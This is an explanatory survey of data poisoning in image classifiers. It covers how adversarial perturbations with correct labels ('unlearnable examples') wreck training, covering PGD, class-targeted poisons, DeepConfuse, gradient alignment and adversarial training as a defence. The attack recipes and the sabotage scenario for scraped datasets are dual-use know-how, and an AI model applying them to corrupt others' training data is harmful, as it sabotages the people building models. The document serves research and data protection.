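# Non-robust features as a mechanism for data poisoning and unlearnable examples

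## Non-robust features, adversarial examples and adversarial training

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that a model trained on it performs badly. In one form, the poisoner leaves every label correct and changes the images too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call these changes delusive attacks or adversarial poisons, and often call the altered images unlearnable examples.

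In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) altered the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They changed each colour value by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255 and kept the true labels. A ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on the altered images classified about 6% of clean test images correctly, compared with about 94.6% when trained on the originals and 10% for random guessing. Random noise of the same size lowers accuracy by only about four points, so the damage comes from the specific changes the poisoner chooses.

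A leading explanation is that such changes plant or redirect non-robust features. These are patterns in an image that predict its label, but a small perturbation can reverse their correlation with the label. The idea and most of the tools come from research on adversarial examples, a different attack that targets models after training.

### Classifiers, losses and small perturbations

An image classifier is a function with adjustable parameters θ. Its input x is a list of numbers (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and its output is a probability for each class. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly that output fits the true label y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to y, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Each step of standard training computes the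 gradient of the loss with respect to θ on a small batch of images. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the step moves θ a little in the opposite direction. Training takes many thousands of these steps.

With θ held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x shows whether a small increase in each colour value would raise or lower the loss. An attacker can use this gradient to make an adversarial example, an image that the trained model misclassifies even though it is almost identical to a natural one. Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to this attack. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to 94.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy fell to 0.7% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255.

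Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of the perturbation δ, the list of changes added to x. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to about 3% of its range. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes across the image. On a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by only about 2.3/255. An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7. Results under different norms are therefore not directly comparable.

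### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search for a damaging perturbation within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made central to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With an ℓ∞ budget ε and a step size α, PGD runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
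3. Add α to every colour value whose gradient is positive and subtract α where it is negative.
4. Project back into the allowed region: cut any value that has moved more than ε from its original back to the limit, and keep all values within the valid colour range.
5. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

In symbols, one round is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign ∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y) ),

where Π is the projection. Take a colour value of 100 with ε = 8 and α = 2, so that the permitted range is 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. A single step of full size ε from the original image, with no repetition, is an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

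The procedure above raises the loss. Flipping the sign in step 3 lowers it instead. Lowering the loss on a chosen wrong class t makes the model more likely to classify the image as t, which produces a targeted adversarial example. Lowering the loss on the true label y makes the image easier to classify correctly. This has no obvious use against a trained model but matters a great deal for poisoning. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker rescales each gradient to a fixed length and, whenever δ grows longer than ε, shrinks it back to length ε.

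PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss of a deep network has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The maxima it found were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that attacks that use only gradients will not do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss may exist.

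### Robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that such small changes work because they alter patterns that do predict the class. Earlier researchers tended to treat adversarial examples as accidents of high-dimensional geometry or of too little training data.

Their definitions are for two classes, with y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f from images to real numbers, shifted and scaled so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. It could measure how furry the image is, or it could be a weighted sum of colour values with no meaning to a person. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

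E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data distribution. In words, f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature is robust, or γ-robustly useful for some γ > 0, if it keeps that property when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image separately:

E[ inf over δ ∈ Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations, such as all those within 8/255. A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Its worst-case average is negative, so an attacker can turn evidence for the right class into evidence for the wrong one. The same idea applies to more than two classes, with one score per class.

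If f is a linear feature, a weighted sum of colour values with weights wᵢ, and the attacker may change each value by up to ε, then the attacker can shift f by up to ε·Σ|wᵢ|. The worst-case average is therefore ρ − ε·Σ|wᵢ|. When f draws on thousands of colour values, Σ|wᵢ| can be large even if each weight is small, so thousands of invisible changes can together make the worst-case average negative. Robustness also depends on the budget ε, so the same feature may be robust at 2/255 and non-robust at 8/255.

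The standard training objective does not favor robust features over non-robust ones, because any useful feature lowers the loss, whether or not a person could see it.

### The relabelling experiment

If this account is right, a network should be able to learn a task from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set to test this. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. Then, for each training image x with label y, they chose a target class t and ran PGD to lower the classifier's loss on t (100 steps of size 0.1, staying within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from x). They stored the perturbed image with the label t. To a person, the labels look wrong, since an obvious cat may be labeled "deer". They then trained a new network on these pairs in the ordinary way and tested it on clean images with their true labels.

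The new network classified 63.3% of the clean test images correctly when the targets were chosen at random, and 43.7% when a fixed rule moved every class to the next one in the list. A network trained on the original data classified 95.3% correctly.

The 43.7% accuracy under the fixed rule is more informative than the 63.3% with random targets. With random targets, an image's visible content has almost nothing to do with its new label, but the perturbation can leak a little robust signal towards t, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, and this could account for a small part of the 63.3%. The fixed rule rules out this explanation. Every cat is labelled "deer", so a network that learned from the visible cat would classify clean cats as deer and score near zero. It can reach 43.7% only by picking up the faint signal of the target class, even though a strong, visible cue predicts the training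 label just as well.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five different architectures on a fixed-rule dataset made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on clean test images after this training, the more often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of that architecture. Different networks seem to learn similar non-robust features. This helps a poisoner, who usually doesn't know what model someone will train later.

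Later studies have reproduced the result. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-target version on five datasets of small medical images. Accuracy was above chance on all five, for example 59.24% on a dataset of tissue slides where guessing gives 11%.

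But networks learn nothing useful from some adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues constructed perturbations that fool one network but leave the outputs of separately trained copies unchanged. Networks trained on those images with the target labels scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with the fixed rule, which is about chance. They call these examples adversarial bugs because they exploit flaws specific to one set of parameters. The bugs were much rarer at a larger perturbation budget. By their measure, about 40% of the successful PGD examples against an ordinary network at 3/255 barely changed the outputs of the other copies, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. Since poisoning experiments on CIFAR-10 usually use a budget of 8/255, the bugs probably matter little there.

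*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) raises a different objection, to the word "feature". It found that the non-robust features that serve a supervised classifier well are hardly usable in three kinds of self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that these features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, with little meaning beyond it. They may well be right, but a supervised network can still learn a class signal from a perturbation too faint for a person to notice, which is all that the study of poisoning requires.

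### Adversarial training

Two averages separate ordinary performance from performance under attack. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, who also argue that adversarial training defends against delusive attacks, use both. For a data distribution D, the natural risk is the expected loss on unperturbed inputs,

R_nat(θ, D) = E[ L(θ, x, y) ],

and the adversarial risk is the expected loss when the worst input within radius ε replaces each x:

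R_adv(θ, D) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. In practice, researchers can only estimate robust accuracy using the best attack they have, so a published figure may be too high.

Adversarial training minimizes adversarial risk instead of the natural risk that standard training minimizes. The version by Mądry and colleagues adds one stage to each training step. After drawing a batch of images, it runs PGD on each one against the current network to raise the loss on the true label. It then updates θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images, still with their true labels. It discards the perturbations after the update and starts PGD from a new random point the next time the same image is used. For their CIFAR-10 networks,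 they used 7 PGD steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a scale of 0 to 255.

It is not obvious that this works, because the update ignores that changing θ also changes which perturbation is worst. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the exact maximum still gives a descent direction for the adversarial risk when the functions are smooth. Neural networks are not smooth in the required sense and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply. The main evidence for the method is that the adversarial loss fell steadily throughout training.

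By definition, the inner maximization can turn any non-robust feature against the true label within the chosen radius. A network that relies heavily on such features therefore has a high adversarial risk, and adversarial training reduces that reliance. Crawford and colleagues found that an attacker had to change colour values by about 0.013 on average to alter the predictive features of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and by about 0.051, four times as much, for an adversarially trained one.

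Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data, as one would expect if the discarded features were useful. In 2017, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on clean data and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys published robust models. The best CIFAR-10 model it lists at the same ℓ∞ budget has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under a stronger set of attacks. Across the models in that category, clean accuracy still averages 7.6 points below that of standard models with the same or a closely related architecture.

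### Fixed perturbations and fresh ones

Adversarial training and training on a poisoned dataset can look like the same thing, since in both cases a network learns from adversarial images with correct labels. The difference lies in when someone computes the perturbations, and against which network. A poisoner computes δᵢ for each image once, typically against a crafting model that has already been trained, and then releases the images. Whoever trains on them solves

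min over θ of Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ),

in which every δᵢ is a constant. Adversarial training solves

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ),

in which δ changes whenever θ does. With fixed perturbations the network only has to fit one point near each original image, and nothing constrains it anywhere else nearby. Fowl and colleagues found that their ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly and only about 6% of the clean originals, although each original lay within 8/255 of an image that the network got right. Adversarial training with a radius of 8/255 works directly against such an outcome, because the clean original is one of the points that the inner maximization can reach.

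Recomputing perturbations during training is not enough if the search for them is weak. When Mądry and colleagues did this using single-step FGSM with a large ε, the network overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces. It did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. A constant δᵢ gives the network an even narrower set of perturbed images. Once θ has moved away from the crafting model, δᵢ is no longer the worst perturbation for the network being trained, and if it co-occurs with the label often enough, the network can learn it like any other feature.

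## What a delusive attack is, and what it is not

A delusive attack depends on the victim learning such fixed perturbations. Tao and colleagues describe it as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. Someone draws n labelled images from the data distribution D.
2. The attacker adds a perturbation of size at most ε to some or all of the images and leaves every label alone.
3. The defender trains a model on the result.
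4. The model's natural risk, measured on clean data from D, is the score. The attacker wants it high and the defender wants it low.

Fowl and colleagues call the two players the poisoner and the victim. In their version, the victim trains a model from scratch, and the poisoner doesn't know the victim's architecture, starting parameters or training routine.

In symbols, the poisoner wants to solve

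max over δ₁, …, δₙ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of E[ L(θ\*(δ), x, y) ],

where θ\*(δ) is the θ that minimizes Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

This is a bilevel problem, meaning one optimization is nested inside another. To score a set of perturbations, the poisoner must first work out which model the victim would get from it. Tao and colleagues state the same problem for whole distributions, using a distance that becomes infinite if any label changes.

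### Why the bilevel problem is too hard for deep networks

To improve the perturbations by gradient steps, the poisoner needs to know how the trained parameters θ\* would move if some δᵢ changed slightly. Simple models allow an exact answer. At the minimum, the gradient of the training loss with respect to θ is zero, and it must stay zero as δ changes, so

dθ\*/dδ = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L_train/∂θ∂δ,

where L_train is the inner sum and H is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to θ. With a few hundred parameters a computer solves this instantly. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so H would have more than 10¹⁴ entries. Training also stops short of an exact minimum, and different runs end in different places.

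The poisoner could instead backpropagate through the whole of training, but Fowl and colleagues point out that this requires unrolling the entire training run for each step on the perturbations. Memory is also a problem. Fifty passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 take about 19,500 training steps, and storing a ResNet-18's parameters after each one would require roughly 870 gigabytes.

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, avoided storing the earlier parameters by running the training steps in reverse to recompute them. This let them attack neural networks without a simpler stand-in model, but according to Fowl and colleagues the method is ineffective against deep networks. Practical attacks on deep networks replace the bilevel problem with an easier one.

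### From worm signatures to support vector machines

The term "delusive attack" dates from 2006, when Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph*, attacked Polygraph, a system that learns to recognize internet worms from samples of their network traffic. One of Polygraph's learners collects the byte strings that occur in every worm sample and blocks any traffic that contains all of them.

A worm's author can fool this learner without any wrong labels. The author puts 400 meaningless byte strings into every copy of the worm, waits for them to appear in the signature, and then leaves one out, so the signature misses every new copy. Once the learner catches one of these copies and updates the signature, the author drops another string. In a simulation with a million vulnerable computers, Polygraph stopped an ordinary shape-changing worm after it had infected 4,990 of them, but the worm with the meaningless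 strings infected 330,000.

In a version that needs no such timing, each copy of the worm includes each of α strings with probability p. After s samples, about α·pˢ of the strings have appeared in every sample by chance, and the signature misses, on average, a fraction 1 − p^(α·pˢ) of new worms. With α = 400 and p = 0.995, the signature still misses about 52% of new worms after 200 samples.

Newsome and colleagues found that neither trick worked on Polygraph's Bayes learner, which combines the evidence from each string instead of requiring all of them, so they had to design a different attack. But deep networks can behave much like the learner that the trick fooled. When Tao and colleagues added one faint random pattern to all images of a class, the trained network seemed to rely on the pattern alone, although the images still had plenty of natural features. The worm's author had to remove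 the false clue from later worms, but the poisoner has an easier job because clean photographs never contained the pattern.

The bilevel approach came from a separate line of work. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier that separates two classes with the widest-margin boundary. The classifier's exact solution shifts smoothly as one training point moves, so they could compute how each small move would affect the error. They repeatedly moved the point in the direction that increased the error, re-solving for the boundary after every step. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, adding a single point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

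The attack by Biggio and colleagues was not delusive, because it started from a copy of a real image with its label flipped and did not limit how much the image could change. Later work adopted their idea of following the gradient of the victim's test error through the victim's training.

### Three approximations for deep networks

*Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) first showed that a delusive attack on deep networks was feasible. Its method, called DeepConfuse or L2C, trains an auto-encoder, a network that takes an image and outputs an array of the same shape, to produce a perturbation for any image. The last layer limits every value in the perturbation to between −ε and ε.

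Each round trains a new, randomly initialized classifier on the perturbed images and records its parameters during training. For each recorded set of parameters, the program then computes how one more training step on perturbed images would change the classifier, and adjusts the auto-encoder so that the step would leave the classifier with a higher loss on clean images. Each adjustment therefore accounts for one training step instead of thousands. Feng and colleagues ran 500 rounds.

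With a budget of 0.032 of the colour range, about 8/255, a small network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.32% to 0.25%, but with a budget of 0.3, which is large enough for the changes to be visible. Random forests and support vector machines trained on the perturbed digits also did badly, so the damage is not limited to neural networks.

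The drawback of DeepConfuse is its computation time. Tao and colleagues found that it took 7,411.9 minutes on CIFAR-10, just over five days, while methods that train one ordinary classifier and compute all the perturbations against it took 38.5 or 30.5 minutes. They tested four of these faster methods on a ResNet-18, and three did at least as much damage as DeepConfuse. Accuracy was 15.76% after DeepConfuse and 15.70%, 13.58% and 9.40% after those three. The fourth left it at 61.35%.

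*TensorClog* (Shen, Zhu and Ma, 2019) instead uses perturbations that make the training gradients vanish, so that the network stops learning early. The paper reported a 272% increase in test error on CIFAR-10, but the method was designed mainly for victims who reuse a known, frozen feature extractor. It does much less to a network trained from scratch.

Gradient alignment tries to steer the training instead of stalling it. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, adapted it from *Witches' Brew* (2020), which had used it to make a network misclassify a few chosen images. The poisoner first trains a network on clean data and computes the gradient of a reversed loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability assigned to the true label. A training step along this gradient would make the network worse on clean images. The poisoner then looks for perturbations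 that minimize

1 − cos( gradient of the reversed loss on clean data, gradient of the ordinary loss on perturbed data ),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. At zero they point the same way, and a victim who takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images is unknowingly training against the clean ones. The weak point is that the poisoner aligns the gradients at the parameters of one trained network, while the victim model passes through many others.

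That may be why the result depends on how the victim trains. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 93.16% to 36.83% when it was trained with the poisoner's procedure, but only to 55.34% with an independent training script. When Fowl and colleagues later compared the three methods on a ResNet-18 at 8/255, accuracy was 84.24% after TensorClog, 53.67% after alignment and 31.10% after DeepConfuse. The DeepConfuse figure is about twice what Tao and colleagues measured for the same attack on the same kind of network, so small differences between attacks in different papers don't mean much.

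### Attacks that are easy to confuse with it

A delusive attack is, in the terms of Muñoz-González and colleagues, an availability attack, because it ruins the system's normal operation, and an indiscriminate one, because the attacker doesn't care which inputs the model gets wrong. Most other attacks on classifiers differ in what the attacker alters or which errors the attacker wants.

Label noise changes a training example's label but not its image. For example, a photograph of a cat might be labeled "dog", and anyone who looks at the image and its label can see the mistake.

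A backdoor attack teaches a model to respond to a hidden trigger. A poisoner might put a small yellow square in the corner of some training images labelled "bird", so that the finished model calls anything with a yellow square a bird and otherwise works normally. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a backdoored model has to stay accurate on clean data, which is the accuracy a delusive attack destroys. A backdoor also requires changing only a small share of the training set, whereas *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) notes that most availability attacks on deep networks assume the poisoner can perturb all of it.

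Targeted poisoning aims at a few particular test images. The model might fail on one man's passport photograph and on nothing else. Repeating a targeted attack for many images can't produce a delusive attack. Fowl and colleagues write in the alignment paper that some targeted attacks perturb up to 10% of the training data to get a single image wrong, because they work by bending the decision boundary around that image.

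A delusive attack alters a model's training data so that the trained model makes more mistakes on clean inputs, such as an unaltered photograph of a stop sign. An attacker who uses an adversarial example instead alters the photograph itself, just before a finished model classifies it.

Unlearnable examples are also unrelated to machine unlearning, which removes the influence of certain data from a model that has already learned from it.

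### Why checking the data does not help

The usual remedy for bad training data is to have experts check the labels. This fails against a delusive attack because the labels are correct. An expert shown a perturbed image of a cat would confirm that it is a cat and leave it in the training set. Newsome and colleagues made this point in 2006. An earlier attack on Polygraph, which generates worm signatures, had relied on harmless traffic that the system mistook for worms, and more careful initial labelling would have stopped it. Their own attack used only genuine worms, so more careful labelling would not have helped.

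Many automatic filters look for a small group of training images whose internal representations are unlike the rest. If the poisoner has perturbed the whole dataset, there is no clean majority to compare with, as Fowl and colleagues explain in the alignment paper. Even a perfect detector would be of little use because it would flag every image, and Tao and colleagues point out that discarding them all leaves nothing to train on.

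A victim who sets aside part of the poisoned data for validation may not notice anything wrong either. Feng and colleagues ran their auto-encoder on unseen test images and gave the classifier only the resulting noise. It still predicted the right class 72.98% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 95.15% on MNIST, so it would probably also score well on held-back images with the same kind of noise. The victim could expose the damage at once by testing on a few hundred clean images from a trusted source, but this wouldn't show how to repair it.

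### Sabotage and protection

The obvious use of such an attack is sabotage. Many companies train on data scraped from strangers, and a competitor could plant perturbed images where the scraper will find them. Tao and colleagues mention accusations that Kaspersky Lab, an antivirus company, had poisoned competing products. Kaspersky denied the accusations, so the case is at most an illustration of the worry. Tao and colleagues also cite a survey of 28 organizations whose practitioners feared data poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning.

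Most of the papers on deep networks propose a different use, which is to protect data that its owner wants to publish. Feng and colleagues imagine an organization that shares internal data for peer assessment or academic research but doesn't want the recipient to build a good model from it. Shen and colleagues want to make collecting personal data less worthwhile. Fowl and colleagues suggest that social media companies could perturb users' photographs before showing them, so that the pictures are useless to scrapers. That would protect both the users and the company's lead over its competitors. Li and colleagues count such anti-competitive use among the ethical risks of the technique.

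Sabotage and protection use the same mathematics, but the roles are reversed. In sabotage, the person who perturbs the data is the attacker, and adversarial training is a defence. For protection, *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the data owner the protector and the person who trains the model the adversary. Adversarial training then becomes a way to break the protection.

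The reversal also raises the standard the perturbation must meet. A saboteur needs only one unsuspecting victim to train in the ordinary way, but a protector has to stop everyone who ever downloads the data, including people who know about the perturbation and have years to work on it, and can't change the perturbation after release. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers still test most protections mainly against adversaries who adapt weakly or not at all. Such tests are better evidence that a perturbation works as sabotage than that it protects data.

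### Accuracy at chance and below chance

A poisoned CIFAR-10 network that classifies 10% of clean images correctly probably fails for a different reason than one that classifies 6% correctly, although the second looks like a slightly more successful version of the same attack.

A network that has learned only the perturbation should score at chance on clean images. Tao and colleagues measured 10.12% accuracy after giving each class its own random pattern. The patterns are unrelated to what cats or ships look like, so a clean photograph gives the network no reason to prefer any of the ten classes, and on average it is right one time in ten.

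A network can score far below chance only if it has learned something about the true class. A student who knows nothing gets about 10% by guessing on a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, and only someone who can recognize the right answers can reliably avoid them. Feng and colleagues got 0.25% accuracy on MNIST, so the classifier must have learned to tell the digits apart but assigned them the wrong labels.

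They also showed that the poisoner can choose which wrong labels the victim assigns. In a variant of the attack, they trained the auto-encoder to make the victim classify every 1 as a 2, every 2 as a 3, and so on. The victim put 79.7% of clean test digits in the class they had chosen and classified only 1.48% correctly. For this to work, the training images labelled "2" presumably contained a faint pattern that the network also detects in clean 1s.

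Fowl and colleagues give a similar explanation for why networks trained on their own CIFAR-10 poisons reached only 6% accuracy. Their perturbations add features of one class to images that keep the label of another, so training on them resembles training on mislabelled data. A poison that only distracts the network from the image's content would not push accuracy that far below the 10% expected from chance.

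## How adversarial examples work as poisons

Fowl and colleagues reached 6% accuracy by leaving out the hardest part of the bilevel problem. Their poisoner makes no attempt to work out what the victim will learn. The poisoner trains one crafting model on clean data, freezes its parameters θ_c, and looks for perturbations that raise that model's loss on the true labels:

max over δ₁, …, δₙ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of Σ L(θ_c, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

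Since θ_c is constant, the perturbation of one image does not affect any other, so the sum splits into n separate problems. Each amounts to making an ordinary adversarial example, which PGD can do. Fowl and colleagues run 250 PGD steps per image, compared with the 7 that Mądry and colleagues used inside adversarial training. The poisoner then releases the images under their true labels.

This version is untargeted, because any wrong class will do. In a class-targeted version, the poisoner chooses the wrong class:

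min over δ₁, …, δₙ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of Σ L(θ_c, xᵢ + δᵢ, g(yᵢ)),

where g is a permutation of the classes that leaves none of them in place. On CIFAR-10, g moves every class three places along the list of ten, so PGD pushes airplanes towards "cat", cats towards "frog" and frogs towards "truck".

A social media company could perturb each photograph as it arrives, without waiting for the rest of the dataset. Training the crafting model and perturbing all of CIFAR-10 took about six hours on four graphics cards. The method mainly requires a model trained on clean data, which the company would have but a private person might not.

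There is no obvious reason why training on adversarial images should harm a network. Training a new network on a cat image that another network misclassifies, correctly labeled "cat", might even help it, as hard exercises help a student.

### Nakkiran's renaming argument

Nakkiran (2019) explained why such images should do harm two years before Fowl and colleagues. The explanation is in a short addendum on data poisoning in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, his comment on the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues.

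In the fixed-rule version, where images of class k are pushed towards class k + 1 and labelled k + 1, the network classified 43.7% of clean test images correctly. Training doesn't depend on how the classes are numbered, so subtracting one from every training label would produce the same network, except that each of its answers would be one class lower. All the training images would then have their true labels, and the network would assign 43.7% of clean test images to the class before the right one, for example by classifying cats as birds and dogs as deer.

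A poisoner who changes each training image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, without changing any labels, can make a network give a chosen wrong answer 43.7% of the time. Nakkiran reached this conclusion without a new experiment. He added that the method should extend to any permutation of the classes. The class-targeted attack of Fowl and colleagues is essentially that extension with a stronger perturbation.

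### Cats with the features of frogs

Fowl and colleagues' explanation of their own results has the same structure. For the class-targeted attack on CIFAR-10, it consists of three claims.

1. PGD adds patterns to each photograph of a cat that networks in general, and not only the crafting model, use to recognize frogs.
2. The victim learns these patterns as evidence for the label "cat".
3. Clean photographs of frogs contain the same patterns, so the victim calls them cats.

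The victim does learn from the poisoned images. All five architectures that Fowl and colleagues tested behaved like the ResNet-18, classifying at least 99.94% of the poisoned training images correctly but at most 10.98% of the clean originals. The poison therefore works differently from TensorClog, which tries to stall training. The result also differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network does well on the photographs it has seen and badly on new ones. These victims misclassify most of the photographs they trained on once the perturbation is removed, so removing it has the effect of an adversarial attack.

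The victim's errors on clean images suggest that the patterns it learned from the poison also apply to natural images, which high training accuracy alone can't show. Fowl and colleagues found that victims of the class-targeted poison confuse the same pairs of classes as the crafting model, but in the reverse direction. For example, if PGD pushed cats towards "frog", the victim classifies clean frogs as cats. If adversarial images were simply too unlike natural ones for anything learned from them to apply, we wouldn't expect the errors to follow the poisoner's rule. The mild effect of random noise is weaker evidence against that explanation.

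They also tested whether the planted patterns are useful when each image has the wrong label that matches its pattern. They replaced the poisoned images' true labels with the crafting model's predictions and trained new networks. A ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69% when the labels were the crafting model's full list of class probabilities, and to 78.98% when they were only its top prediction. A victim can't use this relabelling as a defence, because it requires the crafting model, and training one takes clean data that the victim lacks.

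This rise in accuracy could also come from the crafting model's labels, which carry some information about its class boundaries. A new network might learn those boundaries even if the images contained nothing useful. As a control, Fowl and colleagues had the crafting model label SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and trained networks on these images and labels. A ResNet-18 trained this way scored 30.19% on clean CIFAR-10 images, far below 78.98%.

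They conclude that the poisoned images contain real features of the CIFAR-10 classes. I think they are right, but the control shows more leakage than they acknowledge. A network trained only on house numbers labelled by a CIFAR-10 model does three times as well as chance, which is 10%. One of the five architectures reached 40.71%. Some of the gain from relabelling probably comes from the labels rather than the planted patterns.

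Another experiment by Fowl and colleagues avoids part of this difficulty. They relabelled the class-targeted poisons and removed every photograph of a cat, so the only training images labelled "cat" were photographs of airplanes that PGD had perturbed towards "cat". The network still learned to recognize clean photographs of cats.

The victim network could not recognize frogs, because the removed cats had been the only images labelled "frog". It tended to classify frogs as trucks, which was the label on the training set's frog photographs. With no planted frog pattern to learn from, the network relied on what frogs look like, so the visible content of an image does affect the victim.

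### When the perturbations carry no shared features

If the explanation is right, perturbations without features that other networks use should make poor poisons. Nakkiran built such perturbations, much like the later adversarial bugs of Crawford and colleagues, for the main part of his comment. He trained one target network and ten more ResNet-18s from different random starts, and ran PGD on the sum of two losses:

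L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y),

where f is the target network, t the wrong class, and f₁ to f₁₀ are the other networks. Minimizing the sum fools f while the other ten continue to see the true class y. At 8/255, the resulting images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained one 0.8% of the time.

A network trained on these images with the label k + 1 predicted the true class for only 2.5% of clean test images. For 75.9%, it followed the visible content and predicted k + 1. By the renaming argument, a victim who trained on the same images with correct labels would classify 75.9% of clean images correctly. The perturbation therefore does comparatively little harm, even though it uses the same budget as the strong poisons and fools its target almost every time. Ilyas and colleagues, replying to Nakkiran, took the result as further evidence that perturbations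 fool other networks when they contain features a new network can learn.

Fowl and colleagues made another weak poison by crafting it with an adversarially trained network. Such a network relies less on brittle features, so PGD should add fewer of them to the images. A ResNet-18 trained on the resulting images still reached 81.79% accuracy, and the other four architectures scored between 77.70% and 85.58%. This fits the view that the damage comes from non-robust features. However, an adversarially trained network also resists PGD at 8/255 on many images, so the attack may have added few features of any kind.

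Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) propose a different account in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, that poisons make a deep network behave more like a linear one, which leaves it less able to learn complex features. They measured linearity indirectly, by how much accuracy a network loses to single-step FGSM, which works best on nearly linear functions. When half of the training images carried Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison, FGSM at 1/255 lowered the network's accuracy by 25.44 points more than it did for a network trained only on clean images. But a network that relies on non-robust features should also lose accuracy to FGSM, whether or not it has become more linear, so this measurement doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

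### Accuracy by budget and dataset

The clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the poisons of Fowl and colleagues was as follows.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Untargeted, 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Class-targeted, 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Class-targeted, 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 0.1% |

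The choice between the two attacks makes almost no difference on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but it matters much more on ImageNet, a much harder test with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, the untargeted poison leaves more than half of the victim's accuracy, while the class-targeted poison destroys nearly all of it, even at 4/255.

Fowl and colleagues think the number of classes is responsible. They found that an untargeted attack can push images into a relatively small number of classes. If it pushes images from 200 classes towards "ostrich", the ostrich pattern appears under 200 labels. The pattern then does little to help the victim model predict any one of them, so the model doesn't use it. A permutation prevents this because each planted pattern appears under only one label.

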